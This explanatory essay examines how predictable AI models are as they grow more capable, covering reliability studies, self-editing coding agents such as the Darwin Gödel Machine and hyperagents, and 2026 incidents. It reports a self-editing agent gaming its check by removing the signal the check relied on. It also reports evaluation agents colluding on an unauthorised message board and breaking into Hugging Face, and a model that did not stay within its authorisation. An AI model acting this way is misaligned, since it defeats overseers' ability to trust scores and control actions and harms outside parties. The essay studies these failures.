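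The models also became less likely to avoid a question and more likely to give a plausible wrong answer. For a user, this can matter more than the overall score. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, an old model answers 50 correctly, declines 40 and gets 10 wrong, while a new one answers 70 correctly, declines 5 and gets 25 wrong. The new model is more capable, but only 74% of the answers it gives are right, compared with 83% for the old one.

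Users may not be able to make up for this by checking the answers. In a second survey, people judged whether a model's responses were correct. They rarely accepted wrong answers to easy additions and to many of the anagrams, which are simple to verify. For the other tasks, Zhou and colleagues found no level of difficulty at which people reliably caught the errors.

The models trained to follow instructions were more predictable in one way, because they were less sensitive to the wording of a question. An earlier model might fail at "Add 3913 and 92" but succeed at "3913 + 92 =". Some sensitivity to wording remained at every level of difficulty.

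Zhou and colleagues suspect that developers caused some of the unreliability by penalising hesitant answers in training and rewarding high scores on difficult tests. If so, that unreliability may not be an inevitable result of greater capability. Their study also excluded models that use tools or reason at length, which are now widely used.

### Do newer models repeat the pattern?

Models that reason at length made some of the same errors in 2025. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports that leading models could solve graduate-level problems but failed at basic logic and elementary-school questions. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind found failures in counting, simple logic and travel planning. They also rewrote famous puzzles to make them trivial, much as letting the boat hold everyone would make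 a river-crossing puzzle trivial. The models did not always do better on the easier versions, perhaps because they recognised the famous ones. These results do not cover the leading models of late 2026, which may well get such questions right.

A model can have high average accuracy and still be quite unreliable. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compares ordinary accuracy with a stricter score that credits a model only if it succeeds on all ten versions of a prompt. On instructions about the number of words to write, GPT-5 had an ordinary accuracy of 96% and a stricter score of 88%, while the smaller Qwen3-32B had 83% and 40%.

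If failures on each version were independent, the stricter scores would be about 0.96¹⁰ = 66% for GPT-5 and 0.83¹⁰ = 16% for Qwen3-32B. The real scores are much higher, so the failures must cluster on certain prompts. This makes them easier to predict, because a model that fails on one version is more likely to fail on the others.

In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained a simple formula, called a linear probe, to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. The prediction was based on the model's internal activations, recorded after it had read the question but before it wrote anything. The study covered several models, including GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that can reason for a short, medium or long time.

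They scored the probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The results below are averages over three mathematics tests, and the model's final answer to each question was its most common answer in five attempts.

| Reasoning | Success rate | AUROC of the probe | Brier score from the success rate alone |
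|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.116 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.079 |
| Long | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.074 |

With longer reasoning, always predicting that the model will succeed is wrong less often, but the probe is worse at identifying which questions the model will get wrong. There is a similar contrast between models on coding problems, where the AUROC was 0.91 for a small model that solved 14% of them and 0.69 for GPT-OSS-20B, which solved 79% with long reasoning.

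Some of this decline may come from the probe. A small neural network trained on the same activations scored 0.79, 0.67 and 0.76 on the mathematics tests, so after long reasoning the activations still contained much of the information that predicts failure, but in a form that a simple formula could not use. Long reasoning also reduced the number of failures available to train the probe by about 40%.

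The researchers also used about 4,000 problems from a school mathematics competition, with records of how students had performed. As the model reasoned for longer, the correlation between how hard the problems were for students and how hard the probe predicted they would be for the model fell from about 0.65 to 0.45. A teacher's sense of what is hard would therefore be a worse guide to the model's mistakes when it reasons at length. This supports Zhou and colleagues' concern, but the result comes from one fairly small model at three settings, so it does not show a trend across generations of models.

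Even a moderately good forecast can be useful. Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes to send each question to whichever model seemed likely to solve it cheaply. On one mathematics test, this matched the best single model's accuracy and cost up to 70% less.

### Does a model make the same mistake twice?

A model's success rate doesn't show whether it will repeat its mistakes. *Beyond accuracy* tested twelve language models three times each as tools for medical assessment. Several models did flawless work whenever they finished the task but failed completely on another run. Someone who tested such a model only once might have ranked it among the best.

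Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied this kind of inconsistency by splitting a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Suppose a person who weighs 70 kilograms tries two bathroom scales. The first always reads 72, so its bias is 2, its variance is 0 and its mean squared error is 4. The second reads 68 half the time and 72 the other half. Its average is correct, so its bias is 0, but its variance is 4. Both scales have the same mean squared error, but the owner can correct the first by subtracting 2.

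Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, so it is 0 for the consistent scale and 1 for the other. A model with high error-incoherence may make few errors, but they vary from one attempt to the next.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models of several sizes. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, 500 software repairs, and questions about the models' attitudes to topics such as being switched off. Each model attempted each question at least 30 times. For the science and general knowledge questions, each model made three attempts with each of ten sets of worked examples in the prompt.

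The model's errors became less consistent as its reasoning grew longer or, when it was repairing software, as it took more actions. Questions that need long reasoning tend to be harder, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were considerably less consistent.

Giving the models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence in all of them except Sonnet 4. An unusually long attempt may therefore be a sign that the model has gone wrong, rather than the cause of its inconsistency. Designers could use the length of an attempt as a warning either way.

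The results for model size were mixed. On easy questions, the larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence than the smaller ones. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew from about 47,000 weights to 5 million, their bias fell much faster than their variance, meaning that they learned where to go before they learned to get there reliably.

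Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That would make forecasts based on an agent's goal less reliable. They caution, however, that their tasks had clear correct answers, whereas developers sometimes train a model towards the wrong target. If greater capability removes the model's other errors, the developers' mistake will remain, and the model will fail consistently.

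Averaging several attempts can reduce inconsistency. For o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged, so the average of ten answers had about a tenth of the variance of a single answer. This works for quiz questions, but not for actions an agent should take only once, such as making a payment.

### A dispute over the measure

Graham and colleagues re-analysed the multiple-choice results and found that error-incoherence can rise simply because a model gets better. They made up sets of nine answers to a three-option question and scored them with the original code. Two of the sets each had eight identical answers and one different answer. The set with eight right answers and one wrong answer scored 1.000, the maximum, while the set with eight wrong answers and one right answer scored 0.125.

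Graham and colleagues blame the way the original method averages answers, which treats the most common answer almost as if it were the only one. If that answer is correct, the bias vanishes and all the remaining error counts as variance. But a different average doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability q and otherwise always gives the same wrong one. With ordinary squared error, the bias² is 2(1 − q)² and the variance is 2q(1 − q). They add up to 2(1 − q), so

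error-incoherence = 2q(1 − q) / 2(1 − q) = q.

For this model, error-incoherence equals accuracy. When a model is usually right, its occasional errors come from inconsistency and a majority vote would remove them, so the score is correct. But it doesn't measure how often the model changes its answer.

For a whole test, error-incoherence is roughly the number of attempts that differ from the model's usual answer, divided by the number of wrong attempts. In the following invented example, each model attempts 100 questions ten times.

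| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it always gets wrong | 40 | 5 |
| Questions it usually gets right | 20, each right 7 times in 10 | 10, each right 8 times in 10 |
| Questions it always gets right | 40 | 85 |
| Attempts that depart from its usual answer | 60 | 20 |
| Wrong attempts | 460 | 70 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.13 | 0.29 |

The larger model changes its answer a third as often, but its error-incoherence is more than twice as high because it correctly answers most of the questions that the smaller model always got wrong.

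Graham and colleagues therefore applied four other measures to the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families: how widely the answers spread, how often two attempts disagree, how often an attempt differs from the usual answer, and how often a model fails a question it usually gets right. In every family, all four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest, even on the hardest fifth of the questions. This is strong evidence against the claim that larger models answer hard multiple-choice questions less consistently.

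The finding about reasoning length is less vulnerable to this objection. Graham and colleagues did not re-measure it, and accuracy doesn't easily explain it. Models are less accurate on questions that need long reasoning, which by itself would tend to lower error-incoherence, yet error-incoherence rose. When the researchers compared attempts at the same question, accuracy was nearly equal, so a larger share of error from variance probably meant more variance. The objection also doesn't apply to the experiment with small networks, although those networks are very different from any system people use.

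Graham and colleagues add that even a coherent agent can give different answers if a question is ambiguous or the agent has no preference about the result. When researchers made GPT-4o choose between people of different nationalities, its preferences seemed inconsistent. When another team added a neutral option, the model chose that option every time.

They wrote 175 questions of their own to avoid both problems. On these, ordinary models took an average of 1.06 positions per question, or a spread of 0.06 nats (the unit of entropy when logarithms are natural). The 16 models ranged from GPT-4o Mini to Claude Fable 5. Depending on the model, all 20 answers took the same position on 71% to 94% of the questions. Adding a threat, a bribe or some other irrelevant detail to a separate set of factual questions made little difference.

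These figures are reassuring about short, clear questions, but they don't contradict the finding about long reasoning, because the researchers set most of the reasoning models to answer without reasoning and tested none of the models as agents. Twenty attempts can also miss rare contradictions. If a model takes an opposing position 1% of the time, the chance of seeing it at least once in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

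### Which forecasts have become easier?

Capability has had different effects on the five prediction targets.

| Prediction target | Effect of greater capability |
|---|---|
| A single output | Unknown, because these studies scored answers and positions, not exact words |
| The spread of outputs | Narrower on multiple-choice questions, but wider in long attempts than in short ones |
| Whether an outcome meets a condition | A safer bet overall, but failures may be harder to pick out |
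| Average performance | Good forecasts of training loss, weaker ones for particular abilities |
| Properties of a successor | Largely unmeasured, apart from its loss and test scores |

The strong claim, that predictability falls as capability grows, is therefore wrong as a general statement about the models tested so far. The best evidence for it concerns the third target. If a bank replaces a chatbot that is right 80% of the time with one that is right 98% of the time, it will have far fewer errors, but its staff may no longer be able to guess which replies to check. If they check at random, they will have to read about 50 replies to find each error, compared with 5 for the old chatbot.

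Most of these studies used questions with known answers and models that did not change during the test. They provide much less evidence about agents that work for days, where a mistake can change every later step. They also don't measure whether people can forecast the behaviour of a model that changes its own code or weights.

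## What has happened when AI systems were set to improve themselves?

Since 2025, researchers have run several agents that edit their own code, and they have recently begun to measure how well anyone can predict the effect of each edit. Engineers faced a simpler version of this problem decades earlier, when they wrote programs that varied a design at random, tested the variants and kept the best ones. The winning designs often surprised them.

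### Searches that surprised their makers

In the mid-1990s, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used this kind of search to design an electronic circuit. He used a chip with cells that software can rewire, so he could test every candidate on real hardware. According to Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021), the circuit had to tell a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz one. After thousands of generations, it could do this without a clock, the steady pulse that engineers would normally use to time a signal.

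In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) deliberately let the evolutionary search go beyond conventional design methods. The resulting circuit was highly efficient and occupied a square of 10 by 10 cells. Some of the cells had no path of connections to the parts that performed the circuit's task, so a human designer would probably have removed them, yet the circuit worked less well when they were held at a constant value. They presumably affected their neighbours through some physical property of the silicon that the wiring diagram leaves out.

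Holding cells constant shows which ones the circuit needs, but this only partly explains how it works. In *Creatures from primordial silicone*, Davidson describes another of Thompson's circuits, which told the spoken word "go" from "stop", and reports that Thompson did not know how it worked. Designers could still predict that both circuits would give the right answer under the conditions the search had tested, because it had selected them for doing so. The wiring diagram was much less help in predicting how they would behave under untested conditions, such as on a different chip.

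*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects 32 surprises from researchers who run evolutionary searches. It defines a surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from what the experimenter expected, so whether a result is surprising depends on the experimenter as well as the program. In many cases, the winning design scored well without doing what the experimenter wanted.

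| What the researchers wanted | What the score rewarded | What the search produced |
|---|---|---|
| A simulated creature that walks | Average speed over ten seconds | A tall, rigid creature that fell over |
| A repaired sorting program | Output with no numbers out of order | A program that always returned an empty list |
| Gentle braking for aircraft landing on a ship | Low force in a simulation | A force so large that the computer sometimes recorded it as zero |
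| A new low-energy arrangement of carbon atoms | Low energy in a physics model | All the atoms at the same point |

In all four cases the researchers worked out what had happened, usually by looking at the design instead of its score. Explaining one surprise did not always prevent another. After the physicists changed their model so that carbon atoms could not overlap, the search produced a result that broke another physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

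The biologist and computer scientist Charles Ofria had a similar experience with a safeguard meant to stop a population of digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, he measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it copied itself faster than its parent. The copying rates rose anyway, because the test always used the same inputs and some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs.

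Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the ordinary environment. This helped, but some organisms now used their faster method only part of the time. One that used it half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and the survivors could copy themselves faster than their ancestors. He solved the problem by tracking copying rates in the ordinary environment and removing any organism that outpaced its ancestors there. The organisms didn't need to intend any of this, because deleting every mutant that was fast in the test left only those that were slow there, including some that were fast elsewhere.

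Lehman and colleagues chose their cases from 90 submissions, so the collection can't be used to estimate how often such surprises happen. They also warn that once people know the explanation for an event, they tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Still, the experimenters could have correctly predicted that the scores would rise, but they were wrong about what a high score would mean.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

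In these searches, the procedure that produced new variants stayed the same. EURISKO, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat described in the early 1980s, could also change the rules of thumb it used to solve problems. But Ren and colleagues report that its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules by hand.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used automatic tests for that job, and the tests also replaced the proofs that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine required. It started with a single coding agent, a language model with frozen weights and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Each round had five steps.

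1. A fixed program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A language model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes a general improvement. (In some rounds it gets a broader goal instead, such as avoiding empty answers.)
3. The parent makes the improvement by editing its own code, which creates a child.
4. The child attempts ten programming tasks. If it does well enough it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents attempt 200 in total.
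5. The child joins the archive if it still runs and can still edit code.

A parent with score s and c children has a chance of selection proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(s − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + c).

An agent that solves half the tasks and has nine children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. An agent that solves a fifth of the tasks and has no children gets almost the same weight, 0.047, so weak agents keep some chance of producing descendants.

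Over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a test based on repairs to real software, rose from 20% to 50%. In a separate run, the score on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Many of the changes were ordinary engineering. For example, later agents could replace a few lines of a file, while the first could only replace the whole file. They also made several attempts at a task and had a language model choose the best.

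The best SWE-bench agent had ancestors at rounds 4 and 56 that scored lower than their parents. The two-gate rule accepts only clear improvements, so it would have rejected those changes and ended the line that led to the best agent. The archive keeps such changes, but it also keeps harmful ones.

How much the edits helped also depended on the model running the scaffold. When Zhang and colleagues moved the finished scaffold to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5%, compared with 19% for the original scaffold. With OpenAI's o3-mini, it scored 33%, compared with 23% for the original. A designer could not have accurately predicted the gain on one model from the gain on the other.

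In a separate experiment, the researchers tried to make agents stop falsely claiming that they had used tools. One variant scored well by removing the signal that the check depended on, so its score no longer showed whether it had fixed the fault. This is the same kind of failure as the empty list from the sorting program, except that here the agent had edited its own code to get the score. The researchers could trace the change because the archive records every edit. They ran all the agents in isolated environments with time limits and found no evidence of malicious behaviour.

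### Did the edits fix the failures that prompted them?

A rising score doesn't show whether the agents understood their failures. Their edits could have addressed the causes, or they could have made many edits that were mostly poor guesses, with testing used to select the few that happened to work. The difference matters to a designer who reads an agent's proposed edit and wants to know what the edit will do.

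The Darwin Gödel Machine's public logs can be used to test whether edits were aimed at the failure shown, because the program usually chose at random which of a parent's failures to show. If they were, they should have fixed that failure more often than the parent's other failures. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) examined 145 edits and found that the agents fixed the failure shown 8.3% of the time and the parent's other failures 11.6% of the time. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it is in the opposite direction from the one expected. The test would probably have detected an advantage of 8 percentage points for the failure shown.

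Edits usually did not fix the failures described in their proposals, but they may still have been useful. The instructions asked for general improvements, and an edit that helped equally with every failure would show no special effect on the one in its proposal. Three quite different failures led to the same proposal, to let the agent edit a range of lines.

A typical edit in the SWE-bench run fixed about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6 others. The average gain was 1.1 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 7.2, some of which was noise from testing each agent only once. The estimated spread without that noise is about 6.4 points.

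Selection can produce large gains from edits like these. Suppose that the effects of the edits follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 6.4 points. The best of eight edits then gains 1.42 × 6.4, or about 9 points, on average. Keeping the best of eight for four rounds would raise a score of 20% to about 56%, even though the average edit achieves nothing. (This assumes that the tests always identify the best edit and that gains don't get harder to find.)

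More detailed simulations by He, which also gave edits an average effect of zero, reached a median best score of 51%, close to the real run's 50%. Nine in ten of them ended between 37% and 65%. When the simulation always edited the latest working agent instead of choosing from an archive, the median was 24%, and the real run of that kind reached 23%. So it may be possible to forecast roughly how far a population of agents will get, even if no one can forecast the effect of a single edit. However, the simulations used statistics from the runs they imitated, so they did not predict the results in advance.

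Self-editing also seemed to produce working agents more often. When agents edited their own code, 49% of attempts on SWE-bench produced a working agent, and this share rose from 43% in the first half of the run to 55% in the second. When the original agent edited all its descendants, the share was 33% and fell from 42% to 23%. The original agent apparently had more trouble editing code the more it differed from its own. Better agents did not make edits with larger gains, though, so there is no sign here that improvement speeds itself up.

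In a further experiment, a small language model revised its own written instructions after seeing a question it had failed and the correct answer. The revision fixed that question 52% of the time and the model's other failed questions 27% of the time. But the overall score fell by 19 points on average, because the revisions also made 31% of the previously correct answers wrong. Many of the revisions had rewritten a line that controlled the length and format of answers. In a second experiment, where the model could not change this line, revisions to the same kind of instructions lowered the score by at most 1 point on average. The two experiments differed in other ways too, but the result fits the control engineers' experience that it helps to restrict what a system can adapt.

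The model's accounts of its own mistakes were also unreliable. In one test, its instructions contained a planted rule to write counts in words, so it answered "five" where the marking required "5". In 6 of 12 cases, it attributed the error to not following the rule, although following the rule had caused it. A designer who trusted this diagnosis would have expected the next version to do better, but none of the 12 revisions fixed the problem. The work has a single author, and its controlled experiments used only small models.

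### Editing the procedure that makes the edits

The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change the procedure it used to propose changes to its own code after a failure. This mattered little for coding, because an agent that gets better at programming should also get better at editing itself. It would matter more for an agent that reviews papers, since getting better at reviewing wouldn't necessarily make it better at editing its own code.

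*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a single program in which one part attempts the tasks and another edits the program, including the code for editing. The table gives the median results of five runs. The coding, reviewing and robotics figures are for the best agent on a final test, and the grading figure comes from runs that started with the original agent.

| Task | Original agent | Best agent | Comparison |
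|---|---|---|---|
| Programming in several languages | 8% | 27% | 31% for the Darwin Gödel Machine |
| Predicting whether a conference accepted a paper | 0% | 71% | 63% for a reviewing agent that people designed |
| Writing a reward to train a simulated robot | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.35 for a reward that states the goal directly |
| Grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems | 0% | 61% | 67% for a grading agent that people designed |

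The zeros exaggerate some of the gains. The original agent failed at reviewing because it answered in the wrong format, and a coin toss between acceptance and rejection would be right about half the time. In the robot task, the agents practised writing rewards for walking forward, but in the final test they had to make the robot raise its body as high as possible. They almost always wrote rewards that taught it to jump, whereas agents from a customised Darwin Gödel Machine often wrote rewards that only taught it to stand tall.

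The agents also added tools that nobody had asked for. One was a program that recorded scores across generations and calculated whether they were improving. Another was a memory in which the agent wrote down what had worked and what to try next. In one entry, the agent noted that an earlier correction had gone too far, so that the reviewer accepted 94% of papers, and planned stricter criteria for rejection.

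Such notes can help designers follow what an agent is doing. They also add internal state that the designers did not plan, so anyone who wants to predict the agent's next edit has to read the notes as well as the code.

Improvements to the editing procedure carried over to a new task. The researchers took the editing procedure from agents trained on reviewing and robotics, held it fixed, and used it to improve a mathematics grader that started at 0% accuracy. After 50 rounds, the best grader was 62% accurate. With the original editing procedure, the median accuracy was 0%, and adding only the task-solving part from the earlier runs raised it to 10%.

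It is less clear whether these gains compound. After the transferred agents edited themselves for another 200 rounds, they reached 64%, compared with 61% for agents that started from scratch, a difference that could easily be chance. In the November 2026 version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues write that their results do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. The agents could not change the language model's weights, the tasks or the scoring, and in the main experiments they could not change how the system chose parents. These limits make the experiment easier to interpret and probably safer, but they also mean it doesn't test a system that can rewrite everything about itself.

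### Forecasting an edit before testing it

*Predict Before You Modify* (Xie, Xu and Jiang, 2026) added a forecaster to hyperagents to test directly how predictable self-edits are. The forecaster is a program that queries a language model with frozen weights. It receives the parent agent's past results and the proposed change to the code, then estimates how the resulting child agent will do on each task.

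A programming task has four possible outcomes: the child produces code that passes the tests, produces code that fails them, stops before finishing, or finishes without producing any code. If the forecaster predicts that the child will score lower than its parent, the agent sees the forecast and gets one chance to revise the edit. The forecaster then makes a new forecast for the revised edit, and the system tests the child regardless of the forecast. Recording the second forecast matters because the first one influenced the edit.

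In one case the draft edit had left a syntax error in the code. The forecaster gave an 88% chance that the child would fail to finish each task. The agent used its revision to repair the error, and the child went on to solve 11 tasks. (The agent had already noticed the damage but had run out of tool calls before it could finish the repair.)

Every five generations, the agent also rewrites the forecaster's code and instructions. The new forecaster replaces the old one only if it does better on the next five edits. The measure is a version of the Brier score for several outcomes,

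loss = Σ (p − o)²,

where p is the forecast probability of an outcome, o is 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the others, and the sum covers all four outcomes. For one old edit and a programming exercise called Beer Song, the original forecaster gave a 57% chance of passing and a 34% chance of failing the tests. An updated version gave 32% and 58%. The code failed the tests, so the loss fell from about 0.77 to about 0.29.

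The researchers ran the system on programming five times, for 40 generations each, and could compare an updated forecaster with the current one 28 times. The updated version had the lower loss in 19 of those comparisons. If each comparison were a coin toss, the updated version would have the lower loss 19 or more times in about 4% of cases. Comparisons from the same run share much of their history, so the evidence is weaker than that figure implies, but it still suggests that the forecasters learn something useful for later edits.

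The researchers also tested the forecasters on edits from the first five generations of selected runs. The final forecasters' loss was between 8.7% and 24.4% lower than that of the original ones across programming, reviewing, robotics and mathematical grading. This test is less demanding because the agent could consult records of past edits when it rewrote the forecaster, and those records may have included the edits used in the test.

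On one set of programming edits, an update reduced the forecaster's loss from 0.617 to 0.595, but it still could not predict well what an edit would do. A forecaster with no information that gave each of the four outcomes a 25% chance would score 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. One that gave passing and failing the tests a 50% chance each would score 0.5 whenever one of those two happened.

The forecasts got worse when Xie and colleagues hid the change to the code and gave the forecaster only the parent's code and the record of past results. Across 15 edits from the reviewing and robotics runs, access to the change reduced the loss by about 16%. A designer who can read the code therefore has an advantage over someone who sees only the results, but most of the error remained.

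The forecasts also seem to have led to better agents. On 166 programming tasks that the system had not used during development, the best agents improved on the original by a median of 13 percentage points, compared with 5 for ordinary hyperagents. The forecasting system used more than three times as much text from language models, but it still had a smaller advantage when both systems had the same budget. It is less certain that continuing to update the forecaster helps, because the comparison with a forecaster that never changed was inconclusive.

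These results come from agents whose scaffolds changed while the weights of their language models stayed fixed. They don't show whether anyone could forecast the effects of editing the weights, which may be much harder because fine-tuning can have widespread effects. The forecaster also predicted only scores on four narrow kinds of task. It might correctly predict that an edit will help an agent pass more programming tests but fail to predict that the edit will also make the agent delete files it should keep.

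The forecaster is an AI system that the agent rewrites. Its success still counts as predictability under the definition in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, which does not require the forecaster to be a person. But people who rely on the forecaster have to trust a second system they may not understand.

### How much AI research do AI models do?

AI companies have begun to report how much their models contribute to building the next ones. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic uses "leads" to mean that Claude does the work under human supervision, a level it calls AL4. Anthropic calculated the share itself and used its own models to rate the work.

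In the same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This claim also rests on OpenAI's own measurement. People direct the work and still set the company's research priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

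The two companies measure different things, so their figures can't be compared. Neither figure shows how much faster research is going. Suppose that Claude's 26% were a share of the time that research takes, and that Claude did its part instantly. If everything else took as long as before, research would go

1/(1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

times as fast. The real effect could be smaller, because people have to check the work, or larger, if Claude also makes their own part quicker.

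Even if AI leads a large share of the work, the improvement loop may not sustain itself. Suppose a 10% improvement in a model speeds up research enough to produce a further improvement of r × 10%, which produces another of r² × 10%, and so on. If r is 0.5, these improvements add up to 10%/(1 − 0.5) = 20%, and then the process stops unless people add something new. The loop sustains itself only if r is at least 1, and r could stay below 1 for years while the share of work that AI leads rises.

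Evidence from outside the companies doesn't suggest that such a loop has started. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into an index of capability. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Epoch estimates the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year, so progress has accelerated little, if at all. However, the index might miss an acceleration in research itself, and models released in September reflect work that began months earlier.

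Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents, which used Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to settle the matter, but they suggest that AI research may be limited more by judging which results are worth having than by writing code. Dario Amodei nevertheless wrote in September 2026 that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". His claim is reasonable under the looser definition, in which people and AI systems improve the next model together, but it would be much harder to defend if it meant that the process could continue without people.

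### Surprises in systems that did not rewrite themselves

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. This was the most prominent surprise of the year, though the agents were not a self-improving system. OpenAI had treated them as isolated from one another, but METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

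METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation scored them, rather than to steal the answers. As in the cases that Lehman and colleagues collected, the behaviour centred on the score instead of the task. It also shows why a record of single agents can be a poor basis for predicting what many will do together. If each agent's messages become inputs to the others, designers have to predict the behaviour of the whole group, and testing one agent at a time leaves out most of what determines it.

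The shared messages may have changed the agents' behavior, much as saved notes would. But the published findings do not describe agents that altered their weights or built improved versions of themselves. OpenAI's forecast failed because its assumption about isolation was wrong, which could have happened even if the agents had never changed.

OpenAI had more warning with GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that the company had shelved the model's public release, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. This is a problem of predicting a successor, since OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and had planned to follow it with GPT-6.1.

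GPT-6.1 Astra did not rewrite itself either. Earlier models may have helped with the research behind it, but OpenAI developed it, tested it and decided not to release it. OpenAI could examine the model before the public used it because it was a separate version. If an agent edits itself while it is working, its designers can do this only if they keep each new version from running until they have tested it.
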